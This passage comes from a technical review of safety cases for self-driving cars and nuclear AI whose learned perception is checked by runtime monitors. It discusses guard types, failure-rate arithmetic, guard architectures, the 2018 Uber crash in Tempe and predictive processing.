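The environmental guard checks whether the sensor can handle the current conditions. Large differences from those conditions are easy to detect. For example, a drone can use a photocell to detect that it is too dark to fly, and the guard can check this at start-up and periodically afterwards. To detect subtler differences, such as an unfamiliar mixture of drizzle, low sun and reflections, the guard has to combine several measurements within a deadline. It might use a confidence measure for this, but such measures are not interchangeable, and Bloomfield and colleagues cite a study that compared more than 50 of them just for judging depth from stereo images. When this guard raises an alarm, the vehicle could slow down or switch to a network trained for night or fog.

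The health guard looks for signs that the network itself is under stress. One method, attribution-based confidence, tests whether an answer survives small changes to the image. The guard first estimates how much each feature of the image contributed to the answer. It then makes altered copies, changing the influential features more often than the others, and runs the network on each copy:

confidence = copies that keep the original label / all altered copies

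If the shuttle's network labels an object "pedestrian" and 62 of 100 copies keep that label, the confidence is 0.62, and the vehicle might rely on its other sensors until the label becomes stable. The method works with any network because it needs no access to the network's internals, but running the network many times per image takes time. The method is also unsuitable as an environmental guard, because an unfamiliar object may receive the same wrong label in every copy, and there is no label to test where the detector has drawn no box.

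The behaviour guard compares inputs and outputs with known limits. It can catch an invalid value, or a pedestrian who appears to move at 200 kilometres per hour. Over a longer period, it can also detect that the outputs have become skewed, perhaps because the training data did not match the real streets. The vehicle could discard a single impossible value and slow down if more follow. Limits can depend on the circumstances, as a safe speed depends on the weather, and for many complex behaviours nobody can define them. A more basic weakness is that the guard cannot catch a wrong output that looks normal, such as a pedestrian beside the road labelled as a lamp post.

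Bloomfield and colleagues list temporary course corrections, reduced speed or capability, a temporary halt, and abandoning the journey as responses, but do not tie each guard to a particular one. If every sensor fails, the vehicle needs an "eyes closed" strategy, the simplest being to slow down and stop. They leave the recovery branch of the argument undeveloped because conventional software would carry out these actions and engineers know how to assure it. The hazard analysis still has to determine whether braking is the right response on a particular street, because assuring the software only shows that it brakes when commanded to.

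### The recorded doubts

The template's defeaters came from the workshops mentioned earlier. The main ones are:

| Doubt | Proposed answer |
|---|---|
| The implementation differs from the design, perhaps because of bought-in software | Require more verification evidence |
| A guard sometimes takes too long | Simplify it, and raise an alert when it struggles to keep up |
| Guards intervene too readily, or not readily enough, and make the vehicle less safe | Weigh false alarms against misses, and simulate the wider system early in the design |
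| The vehicle leaves its envelope undetected | Define the operating requirements well, test, restrict operation, and argue explicitly that the guards will detect it |
| Nobody can fully verify a learned guard | Use only verifiable learning algorithms, or argue that the guard is reliable, not that it is correct |
| A learned guard is too complex in practice | Simplify it and restrict operation |
| Sensor and guard fail together, for example because both depend on GPS or find the same scenes difficult | Use different kinds of input and separate computers, or justify a level of dependence and include it in the confidence calculation |
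| A faulty component sends conflicting data to sensor and guard | State which faults the design must tolerate, and validate that list |

A team can settle the doubt about timing for a simple conventional guard by calculating its longest possible delay. The answer to the doubt about leaving the envelope is weaker, because an explicit argument that the guards will detect this mostly restates what the team has to show. The golf cart's unwanted stops show that the doubt about guards triggering too readily is realistic.

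Bloomfield and colleagues also recorded some doubts that they left outside this template. For example, a person may not take over properly when the monitor fails, and the monitor may go out of date as the sensor or its surroundings change.

### How one doubt expanded the argument

The guard claim divides into one claim for each guard, and a side claim has to justify combining them. At first, only evidence from modelling and analysis supported the side claim.

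An illustration with invented numbers shows what a reviewer might object to. Suppose that the shuttle's environmental and health guards each miss 20% of the sensor's failures, and the behaviour guard misses 25%. A model that treats the guards as independent predicts that all three miss the same failure 1 time in 100:

0.20 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.01

In the case of the pedestrian labelled as a lamp post, none of the three guards raises an alarm, because the weather is normal, the label stays the same under small changes to the image, and lamp posts are allowed. The guards do not miss this error by chance, and the model does not include such cases.

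Bloomfield and colleagues responded to this kind of challenge by expanding the side claim in two ways. They added steps between the model's results and the claim that the guards work together. They also treated the model's validity as a separate point to argue for, because results about a model support a claim about real guards only if the model is valid.

They also added a pattern for recording doubt. It starts with a claim and the confidence that the modelling gives it, then adds defeaters about whether the guards interpret the confidence measures correctly and whether the model is faithful enough to the real system. A calculation step combines the original confidence with these doubts to give a revised confidence, and a side claim must justify the method of calculation. Another defeater is that an attacker might use the monitor to stop the shuttle, by crafting inputs that push the confidence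 value out of range and force the vehicle into its degraded mode.

The revised template connects this expansion to the rest of the monitor argument. The single piece of evidence is now a small case that shows which side claims and defeaters still have no evidence. The team must then justify each one or declare it an assumption of the wider case.

The calculation step in the example is informal. If the team judges that it has dealt with the doubts, the revised confidence is effectively the same as the original. Trials could provide stronger support by comparing the model's predictions with the failures that the guards miss, but trials raise their own doubts, including how the testers know the right answer. The expansion includes the lamp post objection in the case but doesn't answer it.

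### The failure rate of sensor and monitor together

Bloomfield and colleagues sort the evidence about performance into four layers: general benchmarks, development for the specific task, simulation and real operation. Evidence in any layer can concern the sensor or the wider system that contains it. Each claim names a property and the environment where it was measured. A series of calculations is then supposed to derive reliability in actual use from these claims. The model is abstract. It shows where the calculations belong, and the report refers to methods for doing them, such as conservative Bayesian inference.

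The difficulty is that each layer uses different measures. A benchmark gives an average precision, a tracker gives the share of people it followed, and a road trial gives the number of times the automation disengaged. One example in the report uses 110 disengagements in 1.4 million miles to support a claim of at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. For conventional American cars, the report gives a rate of about 2 beside this example and 4.7 elsewhere. The claim seems to count every disengagement as a crash. Simulations by Google and Waymo suggested that about one in five of the disengagements started by drivers would have ended in a collision. If that held for all 110, the rate would be about 16 crashes per million miles.

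For a sensor with a guard, the basic calculation is short. A demand is an occasion when the vehicle needs the sensor to be right, such as a pedestrian ahead:

undetected failures per demand = sensor failures per demand × share of those failures that the guard misses

Suppose the sensor fails once in 1,000 demands. The result then depends entirely on the guard's share:

| Share of sensor failures that the guard misses | Undetected failures |
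|---|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 demands |
| 1 in 100 usually, but half on hard inputs, which cause a tenth of sensor failures | 1 in 17,000 demands |
| Half, because both fail on the same hard inputs | 1 in 2,000 demands |

The same guard could have any of these results. Testers might measure its miss rate by blanking out the camera in ordinary scenes and find that the guard misses 1 fault in 100. But the camera's own failures occur in glare or in the dark, where the guard may also work poorly.

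Failed recoveries also add to the rate of unhandled failures. If the guard misses 1 failure in 100 and the vehicle responds too late to 1 in 100 of those the guard detects, the rate doubles to about 1 in 50,000.

### Why the failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

Bloomfield and Rushby consider two diverse systems that each fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Multiplying the two rates gives one joint failure in 100 million, but they call this calculation simplistic because some situations are hard to interpret and every component may fail on them together. They point to an accident with a Cruise self-driving taxi and ask whether any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels. Such cases also don't seem to become rarer as developers work through them.

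Testing cannot readily establish independence either. To be 95% confident that the guard misses no more than 1 in 100 of the sensor's real failures, a team needs to see it catch about 300 of them without a miss. The sensor fails once in 1,000 demands, so collecting 300 failures takes about 300,000 demands. Directly testing the claim of 1 failure in 100,000 demands would take the same number, so splitting the system in two saves no testing.

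Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a team can validate modest confidence in independence and can detect signs that independence is absent. The Dstl report gives an example of such a claim, that sensor failures "have been observed to be independent with 90% confidence" after a million miles of driving. The remaining 10% matters a good deal, because if it means a one-in-ten chance that the guard misses half of the failures, the expected rate in the illustration is again about 1 in 17,000.

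The same report calculates that if five independent sensors each have a recall of 90%, a majority vote has a recall of 99.1%. Bloomfield and colleagues add that a team would have to show that the sensors are independent or, more realistically, put a limit on their dependence. If half of each sensor's misses are objects that all five miss, the vote detects only about 95% of objects and misses nearly six times as many as the first calculation predicts.

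Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, offer a way to measure this overlap. Imagine two detectors looking at a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. At best, a system that combines them can be right about two of the three objects, and at worst about one:

share right in every detector ≤ reliability of the combination ≤ share right in at least one detector

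The voting rule determines where the combination falls between these limits, but no rule can correct the error on the dog. Nagao and Machida used images from a driving simulator to show how the limits can help developers choose detectors with complementary errors. In a safety case, a low upper limit is strong evidence against relying on a combination, while a high one is weaker evidence in its favour because it holds only for the kinds of scene tested.

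Models that write software also seem to fail in partly dependent ways. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a finding by Nogueira and colleagues that combining models made their failures less correlated, but improved reliability by less than half of what independence would predict. The finding is about software, so it is weak evidence of how large the gap would be for cameras, but it does show that using different models is not enough to make their failures independent.

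### What diversity can still support

Multiplication is sound for a guard that may have no faults at all. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a guard "possibly perfect" and say that it can support very strong claims. If *s* is the sensor's failure rate and *p* the probability that the guard is fault-free, then even if a faulty guard misses every failure:

undetected failures per demand ≤ *s* × (1 − *p*)

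With *p* at 0.99, the figure in the illustration returns to 1 in 100,000. This calculation requires no assumption about shared hard inputs, because whether the guard contains a fault does not depend on who steps into the road. But the team must justify *p* through design and analysis, which is feasible for a simple conventional guard. For a learned guard, as for the learned detector earlier, *p* is effectively zero.

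A learned guard can still be useful even if the safety case doesn't rely on it. Nuclear plants often have a limitation system between the normal controls and the emergency shutdown system. The safety case relies on the shutdown system, but the limitation system almost certainly reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. Bloomfield and Rushby propose the same role for diverse learned components in a car. These components would reduce how often a conventionally assured emergency brake has to act, and the brake would provide the assurance.

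This claim holds even in the pessimistic row of the table. A guard that misses half of the sensor's failures still reduces the failures the brake has to deal with from one in 1,000 demands to one in 2,000. A few dozen observed failures would be enough to check such a claim roughly. If the guard is worse than expected, passengers get more abrupt stops, provided that the brake does cover the hazard.

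### How well monitors of learned perception work

The guard in the illustration catches 99 failures in 100, or half in the worst case. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) gives figures for a real guard. Its monitor checks CenterPoint, a network that finds road users in lidar data. The monitor summarises the activity in CenterPoint's internal layers with five statistics per channel, such as the average and the maximum. A second, small network then uses four successive summaries to look for signs that CenterPoint has missed a road user. This monitor is a learned version of what the template calls a health guard.

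They tested it on 6,019 frames of recorded driving, about 50 minutes in all. In 918 frames, CenterPoint had missed at least one road user in a corridor up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. The monitor can catch more of these frames if its users accept more false alarms. The counts below follow from the published rates:

| Frames with a miss that the monitor flags | False-alarm rate on other frames | Misses flagged | False alarms |
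|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 24% | 459 | 1,219 |
| 80% | 50% | 734 | 2,561 |
| 90% | 64% | 826 | 3,275 |
| 95% | 76% | 872 | 3,872 |

At the 80% setting, the monitor raises about 50 false alarms per minute and fewer than one alarm in four is correct, so no vehicle could brake at every alarm. About 3% of all frames still contain a miss that the monitor has not flagged. At 99% detection, every version that Yatbaz and colleagues tried raised false alarms on more than 90% of the sound frames.

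Using several frames helped the monitor only a little. It scored 0.704 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.686 for a version that used one frame at a time. CenterPoint's own confidence scores did worse than guessing, at 0.436, probably because crowded scenes contain both more misses and more high-scoring objects. The monitor needs about a millisecond per frame, so speed was not the problem.

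These figures may be harsher than a safety case requires, because distant misses count the same as near ones. But the monitor cannot locate the missed object, so the vehicle can only respond in a general way, for example by slowing down. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as an extra signal that takes little computation, not as a standalone safety mechanism, and the results support that description.

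Another kind of monitor compares two sensors. In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) calculate a safety zone around the vehicle from its speed and steering, then check that the camera and the lidar report consistent objects inside it. Restricting the check to this zone avoids alarms about distant objects that pose no immediate danger. The check cannot detect a pedestrian that both sensors miss, because their lists still agree. Aslam and colleagues tried the method on a model car in a laboratory and assessed it only qualitatively, so they provide no detection rate for the calculation.

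*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines a comparison of this kind with a second monitor that checks for unfamiliar objects and behaviour. Each monitor worked in an initial evaluation, but the evaluation was again qualitative and tested them separately. The design also includes an automatic switch to a conventional fallback path, which the study did not test. A safety case would therefore still need evidence that the vehicle becomes safer after the monitors detect a problem.

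*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) tests the response in simulation. When the simulated car had perfect information about its surroundings, it completed all 54 scenarios safely. With learned perception, it completed only 9 safely, and in the other 45 it hit the vehicle in front or left its lane. The correction method uses earlier data to work out which true situations could have produced a given perception output, and adjusts the output accordingly. With the correction, the car safely completed 33 of the 45 scenarios that had been unsafe, and all 9 that had been safe remained so.

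The method's proof of safety assumes that the true situation is always among those the data suggest. This assumption did not hold in the remaining 12 scenarios.

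## Self-driving cars whose safety checks depend on learned perception

A guard can judge whether a car's next move is safe only if it has information about what is around the car. Bloomfield and Rushby make this a central problem of their report on AI and dependability, revised in June 2025. They divide an autonomous system into perception and action. Perception builds a local model of the system's immediate surroundings, such as the road layout and the positions of other road users. Action combines the local model with a domain model of how things move, including braking distances, tyre friction and human reaction times, to plan what to do.

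Perception and action may both use machine learning, but action is much easier to guard. Conventional software can calculate the consequences of each planned action, using a domain model that engineers wrote, and block unsafe ones. The check's reliability depends on the accuracy of the local model it starts from.

### A geofenced aircraft and a car

In the earlier example of a drone flown by a neural network within permitted airspace, the guard needs no machine learning. Its local model contains only the drone's position, its speed and the airspace boundary, or geofence. If the drone flies at 20 metres per second and needs 3 seconds to turn back, the guard must intervene at least 60 metres before the geofence, plus a margin for navigation error. Engineers can verify the guard without understanding the network, but they also have to show that the drone can do no serious harm inside the geofence.

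A car on a public road has no such boundary, because it must avoid other people wherever they happen to be, and finding them takes learned perception. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" if its guards need no machine learning and engineers can assure them conventionally, and "unassuredly guarded" if the guards depend on learned parts. Developers can sometimes get an assured guard by changing what the vehicle is for. For example, running the invented shuttle on its own isolated track would remove the child behind the parked van from the safety case, but it would also make the shuttle more like a tram.

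For vehicles that have to share the road, Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, define what the local model has to achieve:

any action that is safe in the model is also safe in the world

The reverse need not hold. A model that makes a pedestrian a metre wider than she is still meets the condition, even though it will rule out some safe actions, but a model that leaves her out does not. Jha and colleagues call a model that meets the condition "safely approximate".

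Verifying the action guard shows that every action it approves is safe in the model. To conclude that the action is also safe on the road, a safety case needs the condition above as a side claim about perception. If the condition does not hold, the guard could approve driving into someone even if its software has been proved correct.

### How a test car lost track of a pedestrian

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with an experimental driving system that used cameras, radar and lidar. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. According to its *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system recorded no sensor faults and first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact.

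| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction |
|---:|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown (lidar) | Alternating between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Stationary |
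| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | Collision imminent |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time its label for her changed, it also stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, although they would have shown that she was walking across the road. Without that history, it treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for the system to predict movement, it assumed she would follow the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

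The first detection came early enough for the car to stop, when it was travelling at 45 miles per hour and was more than 110 metres from the point of impact. Under Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the system could brake, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in roughly 2.1 seconds at that speed. But until 1.5 seconds before impact, the local model showed nothing in the car's way, so even a perfectly verified action guard that relied on this model would have let the car continue.

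When the system did recognise the danger, it was designed to wait one second before any emergency braking. Uber had added the pause because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system was also not designed to brake hard only to make an unavoidable collision less severe. According to the NTSB's final report, the car relied at that point on its human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and had been looking down for about five seconds. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. The Volvo's own driver-assistance systems, including automatic emergency braking, were inactive during Uber's tests.

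The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, with Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. The crash therefore cannot be attributed to perception alone. But the operator was there because Uber did not expect the perception system to be reliable, and no conventional guard was working as a backup to either the operator or the perception system.

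Bloomfield and Rushby consider the car's method of sensor fusion (combining data from several sensors) particularly poor. Developers now use better methods, but Bloomfield and Rushby say nobody knows how to assure those either.

### Why emergency braking is an incomplete backup

An emergency brake avoids most of this dependence on perception. It needs only a crude local model, which conventional software can build from radar, and it does not have to decide whether the object ahead is a bicycle or a vehicle. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) think strong assurance for such a brake is feasible within limits such as "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph".

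Many hazards fall outside those limits. Bloomfield and Rushby cite US data on 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers, which investigators sorted into 37 categories. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which current emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. A US rule will require all new cars and light trucks to have emergency braking by September 2029, to a higher standard than the brakes tested, but better forward braking still would not stop another car from hitting the vehicle from the side. Driverless cars may also fail in ways that human drivers do not. Some harms involve no collision. For example, San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services.

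The emergency braking system can also conflict with the main driving system. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, the main system correctly recognises an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system detects only an obstruction and brakes hard, which could cause a rear-end collision. In an example from Jha and colleagues, a car moves over to give a cyclist more room, but an independent lane-keeping system steers it back towards the cyclist. The main system therefore has to predict what its backup will do and sometimes choose a worse manoeuvre to avoid triggering it.

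Bloomfield and Rushby also present the case for simple backups. Countless circumstances can lead to an accident, but in the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve. A backup may not need to identify the circumstances if it can reliably choose the right response. This argument works well for a solid object straight ahead, but it is weaker at a junction, where braking might leave the car in the path of a lorry and the backup must detect the lorry to choose correctly.

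### Seven ways to combine guards and learned parts

Bloomfield and Rushby set out seven architectures, which differ in what the guards check and where they get their local model. In all seven, the main system uses learned perception and learned action.

| Architecture | Learned parts | What the guards check | Can a team assure the whole? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No guard | Perception and action | Nothing | No. Neither learned part has strong assurance |
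| 2. Conventional backup | Perception and action | The vehicle's behaviour, using the backup's own simple sensing | Yes, if the backup covers the hazards acceptably. A geofence can; a car's brake may not |
| 3. Action guard | Perception and action | Planned actions, against the main local model | No. An error in the local model also misleads the guard |
| 4. Action guard and conventional backup | Perception and action | Planned actions, then the vehicle's behaviour | Yes, because of the backup. The action guard should make it intervene less often |
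| 5. Action guard with separate perception | Two different perception systems, and action | Planned actions, against a second local model | No. Without a comparison between them, neither local model has assurance |
| 6. Two perception systems with one local model | Two different perception systems, and action | Planned actions, against the joint local model | Weakly. The argument depends on the two systems making different mistakes |
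| 7. Joint local model, action guard and conventional backup | Two different perception systems, and action | Planned actions, then the vehicle's behaviour | Yes, because of the backup. The joint model gives some assurance that it will seldom intervene |

Several published safety functions for cars are action guards. One is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules from Mobileye under which a car should never cause an accident, whatever other vehicles do. If the guard uses the same local model as the main system, it cannot protect a pedestrian whom perception has missed.

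Giving the guard separate perception might help. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that it could ignore what objects are and surround each one with a generous "safety box". Such a guard would not have needed to identify the woman in Tempe, but it would still have needed to notice that she was moving. They see no easy way to assure even this simpler kind of learned perception. Two local models will also sometimes disagree, causing false alarms. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore prefer to combine both perception systems in one model, although the Uber crash shows that combining them can introduce other faults.

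In 2020, Jha and colleagues objected that a separate perception system would be expensive but would almost certainly get less development and testing than the main one, so it would probably be less capable and less trustworthy. They concluded that a learned guard might do better to share some or all of the main system's sensors and software. Rushby co-wrote both publications, and the later one gives more weight to diversity. A poor second system adds false alarms, while a shared one repeats the main system's mistakes, so a team would have to find out which problem matters more for its own vehicle.

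Every "yes" in the table depends on the conventional backup, so assurance is strong only for the hazards the backup covers. If the backup is a forward emergency brake, even the last architecture has only weak assurance against a collision from the side. The earlier objection to multiplying the failure rates of two learned systems applies here too.

### Predicting what the sensors should report

Jha and colleagues propose building the local model through predictive processing, which uses the model to predict the next sensor readings and then compares the prediction with the actual readings. Many neuroscientists believe that human perception works in a similar way. Conventional perception instead works backwards from an image to the objects that might have caused it, which is hard because many different scenes can produce the same image. It also lets a single, fleeting image strongly influence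 a model that the car has built up over time.

A small difference corrects the model. Jha and colleagues compare this step to a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements. For a single distance:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

*K* = prediction variance / (prediction variance + measurement variance)

Suppose the shuttle predicts that a cyclist will be 20 metres ahead, with a standard error of 0.5 metres. The lidar measures 20.6 metres, with a standard error of 1 metre. The variances are the squares of these errors, 0.25 and 1, so *K* is 0.2 and the new estimate is 20.12 metres. The estimate changes only a little because the prediction was more precise than the measurement.

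If the lidar had reported 27 metres, the difference would have been more than six times what these errors normally produce. Jha and colleagues call this a surprise. It means the sensor is wrong, the model is wrong or something unexpected has happened on the road. The system can respond by adjusting the sensors, the model or the world. For example, it might ignore a faulty reading for a few frames, rebuild part of the model or, if the sun is dazzling the cameras, move into the shade of a nearby truck.

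Prediction can also help a system choose between labels. Bicycles usually move with the traffic, whereas pedestrians tend to cross it. In Tempe, a system that kept both possibilities open would have found the woman, after one second at walking pace, more than a metre from the position predicted for a bicycle and close to the one predicted for a pedestrian. It would also have had no reason to discard her earlier positions when the label changed. Jha and colleagues use the crash to motivate their design, but they did not replay it through a working system.

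A second, slower process handles surprises. It can reason with general knowledge, such as traffic law, and add objects that the sensors have not detected. If a truck blocks the view, the process can add a "ghost" vehicle behind it and give that vehicle a low probability of being there, so that the car does not commit to a manoeuvre that would be dangerous if the vehicle were real.

Bloomfield and Rushby's hidden-vehicle example, inspired by a June 2020 Tesla crash in Taiwan involving an overturned truck, shows how the two processes work together. A car has been travelling 60 metres ahead for some time and then disappears from the sensor reports. A system without predictions might delete it and treat the road as clear. With predictive processing, the missing car produces a large prediction error, because a car cannot leave the road in a tenth of a second. The slower process evaluates whether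 something is hiding the car, perhaps a white truck against bright clouds. It adds a possible truck to the local model, and the perception system starts looking for one there. Meanwhile, the self-driving car can slow down or change lanes.

### What prediction errors would miss

In the hidden-vehicle example, the system finds the truck only because a car vanished behind it. If the road ahead had been otherwise empty, the system would have predicted an empty road and its detector would have reported one. The system might still notice the truck because it covers the lane markings, but only if the system also predicts those markings. Jha and colleagues leave it to experiments to determine the best level of prediction, which they expect to be close to a list of detected objects.

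They recognise the general problem and illustrate it with a system that is blind to red cars. Its sensors detect no red cars, so its local model contains none and it predicts none. The prediction error stays small until it hits one. A small error is therefore evidence that the model agrees with the detector, but it is evidence about the road only if the detector has no such blind spots.

Jha and colleagues want developers to find such blind spots before deployment. The system would build its local model from simulated sensor data, and testers would compare that model with the known simulated world. Jha and colleagues suggest that a few million simulated miles, with added rain and fog, could give reasonable assurance. That is far fewer miles than it takes to find rare accidents, because a system that cannot detect red cars fails often. But a blind spot may be much narrower, such as wheelchair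 users in snow, and the comparison can reveal it only if the simulator includes them and renders them realistically.

Slides from a talk with the same title, by Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2022), list the remaining assumptions, which are that errors in interpreting sensor data are independent, rare and localised. The scheme relies on different kinds of sensor, such as cameras and radar, to compensate for one another's errors, but a team can validate the independence of those errors only to a modest degree.

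The reasoning process may also introduce errors. Jha and colleagues say that its additions can only make the model more cautious. That is true of ghost vehicles under the condition above, although a car that brakes for too many of them endangers the traffic behind it. It is less clearly true of another of their examples, in which a camera on a motorway identifies a bicycle that is really a picture on the back of a van. The system reasons that bicycles are not allowed on motorways and keeps the label "van". If someone has ridden onto the motorway anyway, the same reasoning replaces a vulnerable cyclist with a van in the model. Uber's system similarly relied on what road users normally do.

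Waiting to see whether an error persists also takes time. Cheng et al. (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception*, point out that a car keeps moving between a perception failure and its detection by a monitor, so late detection may leave too little room to brake. At ten frames a second, a car going 45 miles per hour travels another 10 metres if the system ignores an error for five frames.

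None of these publications shows predictive processing working at the scale of a real car. The 2020 paper is conceptual, with no mathematics or case study. The 2022 slides say the idea "needs experimental validation" and mention some results from Jha and others. In 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby still listed assured perception as an urgent and neglected research topic, with predictive processing as a promising approach, and called for people to build and evaluate working examples. For now, predictive processing is a reason to expect fewer surprises, but a safety case could not rely on it.

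### Backups for particular conditions

Bloomfield and Rushby propose improving the conventional backup in the nearer term. They adopt the idea of a micro operational design domain, a narrow set of conditions chosen to suit one method of detecting danger and one response. It applies to a single backup, whereas an ordinary operational design domain applies to the whole vehicle.

In slow traffic, forward-looking radar and emergency braking may be enough. On a motorway, the backup needs to detect obstacles further ahead because stopping takes longer distances. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 miles per hour and 70 metres from 70 miles per hour, before any allowance for reaction time. For the motorway, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using cameras with conventional image processing and slowing early instead of braking hard. A backup designed for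 one type of road can then cause fewer false alarms than one designed for every road.

This adds an eighth architecture to their list, shown last in the table. It has several specialised backups and a detector that recognises the current conditions and chooses the right backup. They consider it the most attractive of the eight, followed by the version with a single backup and two perception systems, and then by the simpler combination of an action guard and a backup.

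The selector becomes part of the safety case, because a wrong choice could switch off the backup that the car needs. In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby expected the selector to need machine learning but thought its task simple enough for adequate assurance. In the 2025 report, they thought that conventional software might conceivably do it. A selector that used only speed and a map would be easy to verify, but it would not detect a traffic jam's sudden end or a pedestrian on the motorway. Together, the backups also have to cover every hazard, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not propose a conventional backup for the side collision at a junction in either publication.

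### The case for assuring perception itself

The alternative is to make learned perception trustworthy enough for the safety case to rely on it. Such perception could detect a lorry approaching from the side, which a forward brake cannot. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how a team might adapt traditional assurance to do this by analysing the hazards, writing requirements, assembling training data of sufficient size and quality to cover them, and training the network with well-regarded tools. Several research groups propose something similar, and AMLAS, the method behind the earlier stop-sign example, takes broadly the same approach.

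Bloomfield and Rushby welcome this as good practice but do not consider it an adequate basis for an assured local model. One reason is that training sets are so large that another AI system often labels them, so they cannot count as high-quality data. They also note that proofs of robustness have worked only for relatively simple systems. Even a successful proof would not show that a detector is correct, because a robust detector can be consistently wrong. Researchers have verified some properties of learned lane detection, but engineers can also detect lanes without machine learning.

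Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same standard to Dong and colleagues' work on underwater and ground robots. The work meets many of their conditions for an assurance case, but much of its evidence comes from a statistical model of the learned component's reliability. They would also want guards and continued monitoring in operation.

Their objection is convincing against claims of very low failure rates. But their own preferred architectures still require trust in learned parts, which keep emergency stops rare and may also select the backup. The real disagreement is over hazards that no conventional guard can detect. For those hazards, a team can either build better perception and accept a weaker claim, or keep the vehicle away from places where they occur.

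### Supervising AI in nuclear plants

Adelard examined similar questions for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a review with recommendations rather than a safety case for a particular plant. ONR published it together with a route map for regulation as ONR-RRR-133.

Adelard starts from the whole system, including its operators, and describes three ways to justify using an AI component. A team can show that the plant tolerates any output the component might produce. It can show that other equipment or people will prevent a bad output from causing harm, which usually depends on recognising when the component is wrong. Or it can argue that the component reduces larger risks than it creates.

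To recognise errors, Adelard considers monitors of the environment, the component's health and its behaviour, as in its template for a guarded sensor. It now warns developers not to rely heavily on monitors to detect inputs unlike the training data, and not to treat a network's confidence score as a probability or use it in reliability calculations. It also notes that most health monitors are part of the AI component or depend on its outputs, so they share many of its assurance problems.

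Adelard's advice on behaviour monitors distinguishes a safe region, where the system cannot cause a hazard, from an effective region, where its maker has found that it works. Normal operation should lie inside both. The shuttle is safe but useless when it stands still in the depot. Driving quickly through a crowd would be unsafe even if it worked in every test. It is hard to draw a boundary that ordinary equipment can check and that still lets the AI do useful work. The clearest successes are geofences, limits on a robot's reach and interlocks on cooling valves.

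Once a monitor detects a problem, the system needs a fallback. Adelard thinks a conventional replacement for the AI is unlikely to exist, since a plant that had one would probably use it instead of the AI. Control will therefore usually pass to a person. This arrangement failed in Tempe, and Adelard accepts that people find it harder to detect and control failures as an AI component becomes more autonomous. An output that is wrong but plausible may give an operator no sign of a problem. For nuclear uses, Adelard considers it most realistic to have a person approve all decisions, or at least the key ones. It would limit full autonomy to uses with no safety significance, or to settings with external constraints, such as a robot in an enclosed space.

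Some nuclear uses of AI allow more time for checking than driving does. The Uber car recognised the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact, whereas nuclear engineers can test an AI-generated design in a conventional simulation, or try a planned sequence of actions on a digital copy of the plant, before anyone acts on it. The AI may then fail often without making the plant unsafe, provided that the simulation reliably rejects its bad proposals.

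### Newer proposals for checks during operation

Research on monitoring perception has moved towards checks on whole systems and explanations that people can read. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) developed a graph of diagnostic information that helps a monitor detect and locate faults. They tested their monitors on Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, by recreating several realistic failures in a simulator. This comes closer to testing a complete car than using single images does, but the tests did not include driving on real roads.

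*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) proposes a monitor that learns readable rules about the conditions in which perception is reliable. Engineers can inspect the rules during design, and the car can use them while driving. Because the rules are readable, a reviewer can more easily attach a defeater to a specific rule. But the monitor is itself learned and often less than 100% accurate, so it doesn't provide the assured guard that the stronger architectures require.

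*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining a learned controller with a monitor and a simpler, verified controller that can take over. This arrangement, known as the Simplex architecture, resembles Bloomfield and Rushby's conventional backup. Large AI models would help turn sensor data into an explicit local model of objects and their relations, which conventional software could then check. Zheng and colleagues accept that perception errors will carry over into this model. The paper sets out research directions and does not report a finished system.

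One of their recommendations is that perception should pass on its uncertainty and report when it cannot identify an object. Uber's system did this several times by classifying the woman as an unknown object. The planning software then treated her as stationary, so a safety case would also need a claim about how the car responds to objects classified as unknown.

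## Retraining, software updates and changing road conditions

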